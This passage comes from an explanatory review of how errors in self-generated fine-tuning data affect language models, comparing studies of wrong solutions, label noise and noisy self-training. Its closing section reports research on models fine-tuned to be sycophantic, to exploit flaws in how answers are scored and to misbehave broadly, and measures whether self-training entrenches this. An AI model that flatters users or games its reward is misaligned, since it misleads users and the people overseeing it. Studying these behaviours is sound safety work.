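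The larger model's decline may also be partly chance. On a separate group of 400 users, which Tang and colleagues used to choose when to stop training, its score rose from 0.217 to 0.254 with RFT, but the chosen version did worse on the test users. The interval in the table covers variation between test users but not between training runs, so repeating the whole procedure could give a different result.

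Another of their methods indirectly tests whether training text helps more when it is close to what the model would write itself. A model without any fine-tuning wrote its own answers, mistakes included, and learned from the better next-token probabilities supplied at every step by a copy trained on the curated data. It scored 0.195 at the smaller size and 0.210 at the larger, compared with 0.225 and 0.237 from imitating Gemini's answers directly. Neither difference is statistically significant, and direct imitation used more prompts, but training on the model's own text showed no visible advantage here.

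Expert data also outperformed synthetic data in a study of medical questions. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, which graded its own answers against a list of criteria for each question. Training on 4,000 synthetic questions with their criteria improved the model, but less than training on 4,000 questions from HealthBench, a physician-annotated medical benchmark.

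The two datasets were the same size and the model wrote its own answers in both, so neither the amount of data nor its closeness to the model can explain the experts' advantage. The datasets differed in their questions and in the criteria for scoring the answers. The closest lesson for RFT is that careful work on prompts and scoring rules can improve results even if a model writes all the training answers.

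Expert-written answers can still be poor training targets. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the ideal answers that HealthBench supplies for most of its questions, and the model's score on the hardest part of the benchmark fell from 0.1988 to 0.0004. The answers included no reasoning, which Ye and colleagues suggest may have kept the model from generalising. Performance on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data. They did not fine-tune the model on its own answers to the same questions, so the result shows a risk of imitating curated answers but not that noisy ones would work better.

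### Small curated sets

*Shape of Thought* cites two 2025 projects, LIMO and s1, as evidence that as few as 1,000 examples with well-designed questions and reasoning traces can teach complex reasoning. A large but noisy dataset may therefore have no advantage over a small, carefully curated one.

But small sets of self-generated answers can also work well, so success with few examples is not specific to curated data. Singh and colleagues got significant gains on MATH from a single round of sampling with only 1,000 questions, and fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on 1,295 of its own solutions worked as well as fine-tuning it on 7,500 human-written ones.

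Small curated sets also differ from typical RFT data in their questions. Curators choose questions for what a model can learn from them, whereas RFT favours questions the model can already answer. A fairer comparison would be to have a model attempt the same 1,000 questions, then train one copy on its correct answers and another on the curated answers to the questions it solved. Training a third copy on the full curated set would show how much the unsolved questions add.

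## Experiments that train on wrong examples on purpose

Training models on wrong examples on purpose is a more direct way to isolate the effect of errors. These experiments are most informative when the same model writes both the wrong and the correct examples, because the two sets then share a style.

A model trained on wrong examples can beat an untrained model, or one trained on human-written solutions, even if the errors did harm, because the benefit of the examples' style and format may outweigh that harm. To show that the errors helped, the model would have to beat one trained on correct examples. If it only matches that model, the errors did little harm but did not help.

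### Wrong answers from a stronger model

*Shape of Thought* made this comparison with solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT. One training set had solutions that reached the correct final answer, and the other had solutions that reached a wrong one. The tests were MATH, GSM8K, the Python problems of MBPP, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The table shows each model's best accuracy after training on wrong solutions, followed by its best accuracy after training on correct ones:

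| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 19% / 23% | 23% / 22% | 53% / 52% |
| GSM8K | 40% / 38% | 59% / 58% | 69% / 70% |
| MBPP | 26% / 29% | 43% / 49% | 45% / 47% |
| Countdown | 16% / 36% | 21% / 38% | 18% / 34% |

Training on wrong solutions gave better results than training on human-written ones in seven of nine comparisons (Countdown has no human solutions). But compared with training on correct solutions by the same model, scores were 2 to 6 points lower on MBPP and about half as high on Countdown.

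The comparison is clearer for Gemma-2-2B on MATH because the runs were repeated. Over five runs, the model averaged 18.3% when trained on wrong solutions, 16.2% on human solutions and 22.3% on correct model-written ones. The errors therefore lowered the average by four points, about two-thirds of the advantage that correct model-written solutions had over human ones. Wrong solutions also did worse than correct ones at five of six combinations of batch size and learning rate, and tied at the sixth.

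Llama-3.1-8B's peak score on MATH seems to be slightly higher when it is trained on wrong solutions than on correct ones. Its average score over training was lower, at 15% with wrong solutions and 18% with correct ones.

On GSM8K, two models scored 1 or 2 points higher when trained on wrong solutions than on correct ones, possibly because the two sets contained different problems. The 27-billion-parameter model produced wrong answers to only 594 of the training problems, so the wrong set covered problems that it found at least somewhat hard. The 594 correct solutions were chosen at random from 6,913, most of them presumably for easier problems.

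Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. Four models trained on each set, with these average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
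|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

When runs with a second loss function are included, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and 94.7% of the gain over the untrained models. Training on wrong and correct solutions also gave similar results when Gemma3-12B generated the solutions, when Qwen3-4B generated much longer ones in its thinking mode, and when the training problems came from science instead of mathematics.

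The errors still seem to have reduced accuracy slightly. In 13 of the 14 comparisons that Yu and colleagues report, training on wrong solutions gave lower average accuracy on the five benchmarks than training on correct ones, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The pattern was less consistent outside mathematics. With the standard loss, the average score on tests of general knowledge, science and programming was between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher after training on wrong mathematics solutions than after training on correct ones.

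The comparison may slightly favour the wrong solutions, because there were 16% more of them and more of them came from hard problems, which Tong and colleagues found valuable for training. But difficulty may have mattered little here. When Yu and colleagues trained two larger models only on problems those models already solved at least seven times out of eight, the models improved about as much as they did with the 3,000 random problems.

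Wrong solutions clearly helped when correct ones were scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when the training set also included 2,560 wrong ones. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The mixed set had six times as many examples and took six times as many training steps, so this result shows that adding wrong solutions can help, but not that it helps more than adding correct ones. It offers some support for a loose cut-off when very few answers pass a strict one.

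### How a wrong solution can still teach

Much of what these models learned seems to have been how to work through a problem rather than new mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base had an average accuracy of 6.9%, but it solved 50.5% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct solutions raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on wrong ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. The model could already solve many of the problems, and training on solutions with mistakes made it more reliable.

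Yu and colleagues also tested models on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. None of the wrong solutions ended in the right answer, so the model must have learned something about the method rather than just memorising the results.

One of their examples shows how this is possible. The problem asks for the product

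$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}$$

which equals 502 because almost everything cancels. In a wrong solution, the model simplifies the fractions properly but numbers them from 2 instead of 1. It then cancels the terms correctly and gets 503/2.

The steps after the numbering mistake follow correctly from what the model has already written, so they are sound training examples even though the final answer is wrong. Solutions in this experiment averaged 1,337 tokens, so a 50-token mistake would make up less than 4% of an average solution.

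Many solutions with wrong final answers have only minor problems. *Shape of Thought* found this in six of ten wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT and seven of ten by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of them answers the question about choosing four courses. It splits the problem into the right cases but gives the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3. In another solution, the same model miscounted and still reached the right answer. The wrong solution is arguably the better example to learn from, but a checker that compares final answers would reject it and keep the other one.

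The loss function also affects how strongly a mistake influences the model. Yu and colleagues compared the standard loss, $-\log p$, with a simpler one, $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the next token in the training text. Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

so a token to which the model gives a 1% chance has 100 times as much influence under the standard loss. If the harm came mainly from tokens that the model found very unlikely, the simpler loss should have reduced it substantially. In fact, the average gap between correct and wrong solutions was about one point with the standard loss and 0.8 points with the simpler one. The mistakes were perhaps plausible enough that the model didn't find them especially unlikely.

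Ignoring unlikely tokens can also discard useful information. The simpler loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 19.9% to 33.9% with short, simple solutions, but lowered it from 46.4% to 17.0% with solutions averaging about 9,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens are mostly random noise in simple solutions, but in long ones often mark important changes of direction, such as going back to try another approach.

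### When the logic is wrong

A response with an isolated mistake can still contain useful reasoning, but this is less likely in some tasks. A Countdown puzzle requires an exact sequence of operations, and a failed attempt may contain no steps towards it. In one example, the model must make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. It works out that 63 − 6 is 57, but fails to make 6 from the other numbers and gives an expression that equals 31.

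Training on wrong solutions still raised accuracy on Countdown from zero to between 16% and 21%. The solutions all followed the puzzle's rules, so they may have taught the models what an acceptable answer looks like. Giving the untrained models four worked examples in the prompt had a similar but smaller effect, raising accuracy to between 6% and 16%.

*Shape of Thought* also tested reasoning that was wrong throughout. The researchers asked Gemma-2-27B-IT to answer MATH problems using invented formulas at every step. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, so 4 gallons should take 3. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26.

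Gemma-2-2B was then trained on mixtures of correct and flawed solutions. Its accuracy was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Before this training, the model scored 12%, so training on only flawed solutions made it worse.

Differences in how closely the solutions resemble the model's own writing can't explain this decline, because the starting loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture, compared with 0.86 for human solutions. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the flawed share, with no sign that a small share was harmless. With 25% flawed solutions, the model lost five of the six points by which correct model-written solutions had beaten human ones. *Shape of Thought* says the model tolerates this share, since it still did about as well as with human data. Part of the drop in accuracy could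 come from having fewer correct solutions. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include a run on the remaining correct ones alone.

The harm depends heavily on the kind of error. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% when trained on ordinary wrong solutions and 8% when trained on deliberately flawed ones, although every solution in both sets had a wrong final answer. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), cited in *Shape of Thought*, found a similar contrast. Language models tolerated many isolated mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, but were highly sensitive to even small amounts of error that corrupted every later step.

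*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* damaged the reasoning while leaving the final answers correct, so its data resembled false positives. The researchers trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, then tested them on problems with as many as 23. In some training sets, they replaced the opening sentences of every trace with the same tokens in random order and left the rest of the trace intact. Accuracy was:

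| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

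A model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences made no clear difference. The model trained with shuffling scored two points higher on the hardest problems, but it was compared with only one clean training run, so the lead could easily be chance.

With 30% shuffled, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on problems like those in training, but by 30 points on problems with 23 operations. Damaged training data can therefore have little effect on familiar problems but make a model much worse on harder ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if noise improved robustness.

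The intact part of a damaged trace was still useful. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained with 30% shuffling scored 75%, while a model trained without traces scored 25%. But a model trained on traces swapped between problems scored six points lower on familiar problems than one trained without traces.

These small models were trained from scratch, and shuffled text is quite unlike the mistakes that a language model makes, so the figures are a poor guide to how much damage the errors in RFT data would do. They are more useful for choosing test problems, because a test on familiar problems would have missed most of the harm from 30% shuffling.

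### Short answers

When the training target is only a short answer, a mistake has no sound reasoning around it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* replaced some of the targets in three tasks of this kind. It flipped labels in sentiment classification, swapped in answers to other questions in question answering, and used unrelated sentences in translation. Scores with clean data and with 40% wrong targets were:

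| Task | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 91.3 → 75.5 | 94.4 → 57.7 | 94.1 → 85.1 |
| Question answering (word overlap) | 35.5 → 31.6 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 85.7 → 73.9 |
| Translation (overlap with a reference) | 5.1 → 1.8 | 44.8 → 42.7 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

Training on wrong targets lowered the score in 26 of 27 comparisons, counting the tests with 20% and 30% wrong targets. The exception was Llama-2's one-point gain on sentiment, but scores can vary by much more than that for no obvious reason. On question answering, for instance, Llama-2 scored 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%.

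The harm may also depend on whether the same errors repeat. With only two sentiment labels, every mislabeled positive review gets the same wrong label. Qwen2-0.5B scored 57.7% on this task after fine-tuning, down from 70% before. In translation, the wrong targets were unrelated to each other, and the two larger models lost only about two points. This fits the theoretical result that scattered errors do less damage than repeated ones.

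Random replacement may understate the harm from realistic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues (2022), cited in the same study, found that the language model BERT was robust to artificial label errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones that depended on the example. Mistakes that a model makes and a checker accepts are also likely to depend on the example. *RobustFT* found harm in open-ended responses too.

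### A model's own mistakes

The favorable results from training on wrong solutions mostly involved solutions written by capable teacher models. Qwen3-4B solved 46% of Yu and colleagues' training problems, whereas Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models trained on its solutions, solved 13% before training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct, so their conclusion applies mainly to isolated mistakes and not to reasoning that fails completely.

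A weaker model's own mistakes are probably worse material, and they are what RFT usually has to work with. *Shape of Thought* tested this by training three models on their own wrong solutions to MATH problems, for comparison with the runs on their own correct ones:

| Model | Number of solutions, wrong / correct | Best accuracy, wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7,044 / 1,295 | 15% / 19% |
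| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,448 / 3,497 | 20% / 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,360 / 5,264 | 54% / 55% |

Averaged over training, each of the three models scored two points higher when trained on its correct solutions than on its wrong ones, even though Gemma-2-2B had less than a fifth as many correct solutions as wrong ones. The differences are small but notable, because the larger datasets did worse. RFT data would normally contain far fewer wrong answers than these all-wrong sets, so the harm should be smaller.

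The ability of the model that wrote the solutions also seems to matter. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% when trained on wrong solutions from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. It did equally well when trained on its own correct solutions, but reached only 15% with its own wrong ones. The larger model's wrong solutions probably contained more sound reasoning around each mistake.

Training a model on its own unfiltered work can severely harm its performance when the tasks are long. In *daVinci-Agency*, the tasks were chains of related changes to real software, with each change building on the model's earlier ones. Training on unfiltered examples roughly halved GLM-4.6's average score. Its score on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software bugs, fell from 0.608 to 0.090, compared with 0.618 after training on filtered examples.

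If a model copied its own typical output exactly, it should stay about as good as before, so a drop this large needs further explanation. The training tasks may have been harder than the benchmarks and produced unusually many failures. An early mistake in a chain can also leave all the later work dependent on broken code, which makes the mistake more like corrupted logic than an isolated error.

Some filtered runs may contain corrections that the unfiltered ones lacked, so the two sets may differ in more than which runs they include. GLM-4.6 judged its own changes by comparing them with human developers' changes, and gave feedback for up to three rounds of improvement. Even with this help, filtering prevented damage more than it improved the model. The average score rose by only 0.016, and scores on two of the five benchmarks fell.

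Unfiltered data can still improve a model if it was produced by a better method than the model normally uses. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images. They asked it to draw the number of objects given by a calculation, such as 3 − 2 erasers. BAGEL did much better when it wrote out its reasoning first, so they collected images made that way and trained it to produce them without the written reasoning.

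The filtered training set contained only images that BAGEL judged to match the prompt. Training on 5,000 unfiltered examples of the hardest calculations raised average accuracy from about 6% to 16%, while training on 5,000 filtered ones raised it to 23%. Most of the unfiltered images were probably wrong, since BAGEL solved only 23% of the hardest test problems even with written reasoning. But it solved just 4% without the reasoning, so the unfiltered images were still much better than its usual output.

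Niu and colleagues used sets of equal size, so the filtered set had more correct images in place of wrong ones. This raised accuracy by seven points. The wrong images did not cancel out the benefit of the correct ones, but there is no sign that they added to it.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

One way to reduce noise is to reject solutions with invalid reasoning even when their final answers are correct. How much this check could remove depends on how hard the problems are. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the model trained only on clean traces wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers to problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

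Rechecking the arithmetic, as Yuan and colleagues did in the original RFT, would not have found these errors. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, none failed because of arithmetic. Nearly half failed because the checker couldn't parse them or they broke basic rules, such as using a quantity before defining it. The errors in the other 51% could be found only by comparing the traces with the problem.

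Almost all of that second group used the wrong quantity in a calculation. In the paper's example, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A trace could calculate the number of organs per manatee by adding 18 to the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands per manatee. The total would be right because both numbers are 21, but the method would fail on most other problems. The checker could detect this error because the synthetic problems come with a full record of which quantities each step needs. Ordinary word problems don't have this record, so they would be much harder for a program to check.

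It is unclear how much removing such traces from the training data would help a model. If invalid traces were as harmful as the invented formulas in *Shape of Thought*, having them in about a quarter of the data could lower scores by several points. But a trace with one wrong quantity is much more like the isolated mistakes that did little harm. A step checker may therefore be most useful on hard problems, where the invalid share is highest, and on long tasks, where one bad step can spoil everything after it.

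## Tests on unfamiliar problems and corrupted prompts

If errors in the training data make a model more robust, the benefit should appear on problems and prompts unlike those in training. The belief that noise helps self-training is older than RFT. Two studies from 2019, one with images and one with text, reported large gains from adding noise to the inputs or inside the network being trained, but neither deliberately made the targets wrong.

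### Noise in the learner rather than the answers

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a network (the teacher) on labelled photographs, then had it label a large collection of unlabelled ones. A second network (the student), at least as large as the teacher, learned from both sets. The teacher labelled clean images, but the student had to match those labels on automatically distorted versions, with parts of its network switched off at random during training. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

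The table compares a network trained on labelled images alone with the same type of network after three rounds:

| Test | Labelled images only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (accuracy) | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Unusually difficult photographs (accuracy) | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| Blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted images (error score, lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| Slightly altered images (how often the prediction changes, lower is better) | 23.7 | 12.2 |

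Some people hope to get these kinds of robustness from RFT. But the student also learned from 81 million extra photographs, so noise can't explain all of its robustness. An experiment with a smaller network separated the effects of noise and extra data on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 84.0% without the extra images, 84.3% with them but no noise on them, and 85.1% with noise on them. Noise therefore accounted for most of the gain. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on corrupted images, so we don't know how much of the robustness came from noise.

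Another of their runs is closer to the question about RFT. They added noise to the teacher while it was labeling the data, which presumably made the labels less accurate. The student's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.4%, so noisier labels seem to have done harm even in a method that depends on noise.

He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, found a similar benefit from noise in translation. Their model learned from 100,000 pairs of English and German sentences and then translated 3.8 million more English sentences. They trained it on its own translations, with or without noise, and finished by fine-tuning it on the human pairs again. One kind of noise was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The other was garbling the English sentences by deleting, masking and shuffling words. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap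 with a reference translation:

| Training on the model's own translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 |
| No noise | 16.3 |
| Dropout | 17.5 |
| Garbled inputs | 17.9 |
| Dropout and garbled inputs | 19.3 |

A model that scores 15.6 makes many mistakes, and He and colleagues kept all of its translations, so their method tolerates a lot of target noise. The final training on human translations may have corrected some of the errors learned from that noise. Better targets also gave slightly better results. With dropout, the score was 17.5 when the targets came from a search for highly probable translations and 17.0 when they came from random sampling.

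The same method raised the word-overlap score of news summaries by 3.7 points when the model had 100,000 human examples and by 0.7 points when it had 3.8 million. All these tests used clean inputs, so they show better generalisation but don't measure how well the model handles garbled text.

Noise matters here because a model that trains on its own unfiltered samples has nothing to learn on average. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the average gradient is zero:

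$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The experimental results are consistent with this. After training without noise on randomly sampled translations, the model scored 15.5 before the final fine-tuning, almost the same as its starting score. Noise gives the model something to learn, because it must produce the same translation from a garbled sentence or with part of its network missing.

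RFT gets its learning signal from the checker instead, so it can improve a model without any noise. The success of noisy self-training is therefore no reason to expect wrong targets to help RFT.

He and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to smoothing, in which the model learns to treat similar inputs alike. They tested this by training a small network to add two numbers below 100, using only 250 examples. Its average error on new sums was 7.6. Self-training on unlabelled sums reduced this to 6.2, and adding noise by swapping the order of the two numbers reduced it to 4.5. If the model gets one sum badly wrong but similar sums nearly right, smoothing pulls the bad answer towards the good ones. It can also pull a good answer towards bad ones, so it works best when errors are isolated.

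Another result from He and colleagues is more favourable to model-written targets. Using only the original 100,000 sentences, they garbled the English and paired it with either the model's translations or the human ones. Training on the model's translations gave a score of 16.0, slightly above the baseline of 15.6, while training on the human ones gave 11.3, even though they were more accurate. They suggest that the model's translations are simpler and easier to fit, which would be a reason to use targets close to the model's own output rather than targets with errors.

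### Transfer to other problems

Singh and colleagues tested whether the gains from ReST-EM carried over to benchmarks whose problems weren't used in training. Training on MATH's competition problems improved performance on GSM8K's grade-school problems, and repeated rounds improved it further. Training on APPS's programming problems improved performance on HumanEval, but the second round reversed some of the gain. On both transfer tests, training on the models' own solutions again worked better than training on human-written ones, though the models' solutions again outnumbered the human-written ones.

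Results were also encouraging on tests less similar to the training data. The trained models did not get much worse at any of the 23 varied reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard, and the model trained on MATH did better on them than the original when it wrote out its reasoning. The MATH-trained model also beat every model in the comparison except GPT-4 on the 2023 Hungarian high school mathematics final, which Singh and colleagues marked by hand.

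Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found less favourable results in *Progress or Regress?* They first fine-tuned models on the worked solutions in a dataset. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers to every training problem from the model and trained it on the correct ones. Accuracy on familiar kinds of problems rose, for example from 61.8% to 68.9% on GSM8K for Mistral-7B, but usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

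The Mistral models trained on GSM8K were then tested on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell over the rounds, so training on self-generated answers made the model better at grade-school problems but worse at less familiar ones. Because the rounds started from a model trained on curated solutions, this decline is evidence against the idea that RFT data improves robustness. However, the later models had also trained for longer, and no run spent the extra training on more curated data.

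The gap between easy and hard algebra problems widened too. Wu, Li and Liu measure it as

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on easiest level} - \text{accuracy on hardest level}}{\text{accuracy on easiest level}}$$

This measure can rise even if scores at both levels fall by the same number of points. A fall from 60% to 55% on the easiest problems and from 15% to 10% on the hardest would raise it from 0.75 to 0.82. A rise therefore doesn't prove by itself that scores fell more on the hard problems.

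The models' answers, both right and wrong, also became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. With up to 64 tries per problem, the first-round model could solve nearly all the problems that later models had newly learned to solve, so much of the improvement was in reliability. This evidence is weak for one of the four benchmarks, a multiple-choice test with five options, because random guessing would almost certainly find the right option in 64 tries.

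Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that ReST-EM improved the larger PaLM 2 model for every number of attempts they tried, with the biggest advantage usually at one attempt. The two findings are compatible, because a model can write more uniform answers and still solve more problems. But the training also differed in ways that could matter:

- Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round, which they had found better for transfer to HumanEval. Wu, Li and Liu continued training the current model.
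- Singh and colleagues capped the number of correct answers per problem. Wu, Li and Liu describe a training set with every correct answer, which gives easy problems more weight.

The loss of transfer may therefore come from these choices rather than from RFT in general. Both studies used models now far behind the best available, and stronger models may respond differently. Neither study varied the share of errors in the data, so neither shows whether flawed answers helped or hurt transfer.

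### Keeping other skills

A model can also lose skills it already had when it trains on a new task. Self-generated data seems to limit this loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, a later version of *Clear Minds Think Alike*, trained models on either Python problems or MATH and then tested them on four other benchmarks. For the self-generated data, each model answered every problem 32 times, and they kept a correct answer with low perplexity. The table gives the average relative change on the other benchmarks, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as −20%:

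| Model and training task | Human solutions | Model's own correct solutions | Human solutions, surprising tokens ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Python | −34.7% | +3.1% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1% | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Python | −38.2% | −8.1% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7% | −1.7% | −2.9% |

The last column shows the results of a test of their explanation. Human solutions contain more tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, and these may force larger changes to its parameters. Wu, Tam and colleagues therefore excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this excluded tokens with a probability below 40%, a little under a quarter of the total. These tokens stayed in the context, but the model was not trained to produce them.

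This protected other skills about as well as self-generated data did, even though humans wrote the solutions and nobody had added errors to them. Training data that is close to the model's own output can therefore produce this kind of robustness without noisy targets.

Other runs suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. For Gemma 2 2B trained on Python, ignoring a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss of other skills from 38.2% to 8.6%, and ignoring the most predictable quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Ignoring the surprising tokens worked best, but most of the protection came from ignoring some tokens, regardless of which ones.

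The learning rate also had a large effect. When Wu, Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on human Python solutions with a learning rate 200 times lower, its scores on other tasks fell by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and its Python score ended slightly above the original model's instead of slightly below. The large losses in the table are therefore partly a result of training on unfamiliar text with too high a learning rate. Self-generated data may be most useful for limiting the damage from badly chosen training settings.

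They also varied how many of the self-generated Python answers were correct, which is a rare direct test of whether errors affect performance outside the training task. Gemma 2 2B's score on each of the four other benchmarks differed by at most one percentage point whether all, about half or none of its training answers were correct. But the training set was small, and all three versions scored slightly below the original model on the Python problems. Training that changes a model so little may not reveal whether errors help or harm it.

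Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, found a similar pattern in models that read images. They taught the models to solve jigsaw puzzles of nine pieces, the task behind the partial-credit reward for grid positions. One training set had only the answers, and another had reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer. The third had correct solutions that a model of the same type had written during reinforcement learning. All three were used for ordinary SFT, with these results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

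| Training data | Puzzles solved | Finding a described object | Avoiding invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| Answers only | 53% | 6.1 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4o's reasoning | 70% | 74.2 | 69.4 |
| Model-written correct solutions | 70% | 84.6 | 85.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model also kept more of its old skills after training on the model-written solutions than on GPT-4o's reasoning. The exceptions were two document-reading tests, where the smaller model did slightly better after training on GPT-4o's text. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reasoning tended to have high perplexity under the original model, while the original model already gave moderate probability to the model-written solutions.

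However, GPT-4o's reasoning may simply have been worse. GPT-4o solved none of the test puzzles on its own, so it had to justify answers it could not find. The models also trained on its reasoning for longer, 4,100 steps compared with 2,670 for the smaller model. The third dataset would have been hard to produce with RFT alone, because the original model solved no test puzzles either and a full-marks cut-off would probably have kept almost nothing.

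Both studies measure whether models keep skills they already have. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether they can solve new kinds of problems, and a model could keep all its old skills by learning very little.

### Corrupted prompts

None of these experiments uses misspelt, reworded or distracting prompts to compare an RFT-trained model with one trained on curated data. The 2019 image study tested corrupted inputs, but its student model had been trained on distorted images. RFT leaves its prompts unchanged, so it provides no comparable training.

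Claims about robustness in this literature therefore often rest on measurements that don't involve altered prompts. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM's transfer as robust because the models did well on clean problems from other benchmarks. Wu, Tam and colleagues use the word to mean keeping skills during training. Wu, Li and Liu infer robustness from varied answers rather than measuring it with altered prompts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* comes closer to the claim that noisy data improves robustness, since it credits noisy but diverse data, but its evidence also comes from different tasks rather than altered prompts.

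A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train one copy of a model on curated answers and another on its own accepted answers to the same prompts, then test both on clean problems and on altered versions of those problems. Testing a third copy, trained on the accepted answers after people replaced the flawed ones with sound ones, would show whether the errors caused any difference.

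Scores on the clean prompts would matter as much as scores on the altered ones. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 70% to 60% when the prompts contain typing errors, and another's falls from 58% to 55%. The second would be more robust only in the narrow sense that it loses less accuracy, because the first still solves more of the altered problems.

Such a test should also include mistakes in the model's own reasoning, because training on flawed traces might teach a model either to correct a wrong step or to make a second mistake that cancels it out. Researchers could give trained models half-finished solutions to new problems, each with one wrong step, and count how often they recover.

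### When self-training reinforces unwanted behaviour

Responding consistently to altered prompts isn't always an improvement, because a model can be consistently wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They then had the models produce new answers, trained them on those answers, and measured the misbehaviour again.

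The results depended on the type of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how answers are scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy) | 25% |

In the sycophancy tests, a user proposed a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and asked whether it was right. Agreeing is the same simple strategy every time, and the models' sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Their attempts to exploit the scoring varied much more. Africa and Mani suggest that self-training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies from case to case. This resembles the theoretical result that repeated errors can grow under filtering while scattered ones shrink.

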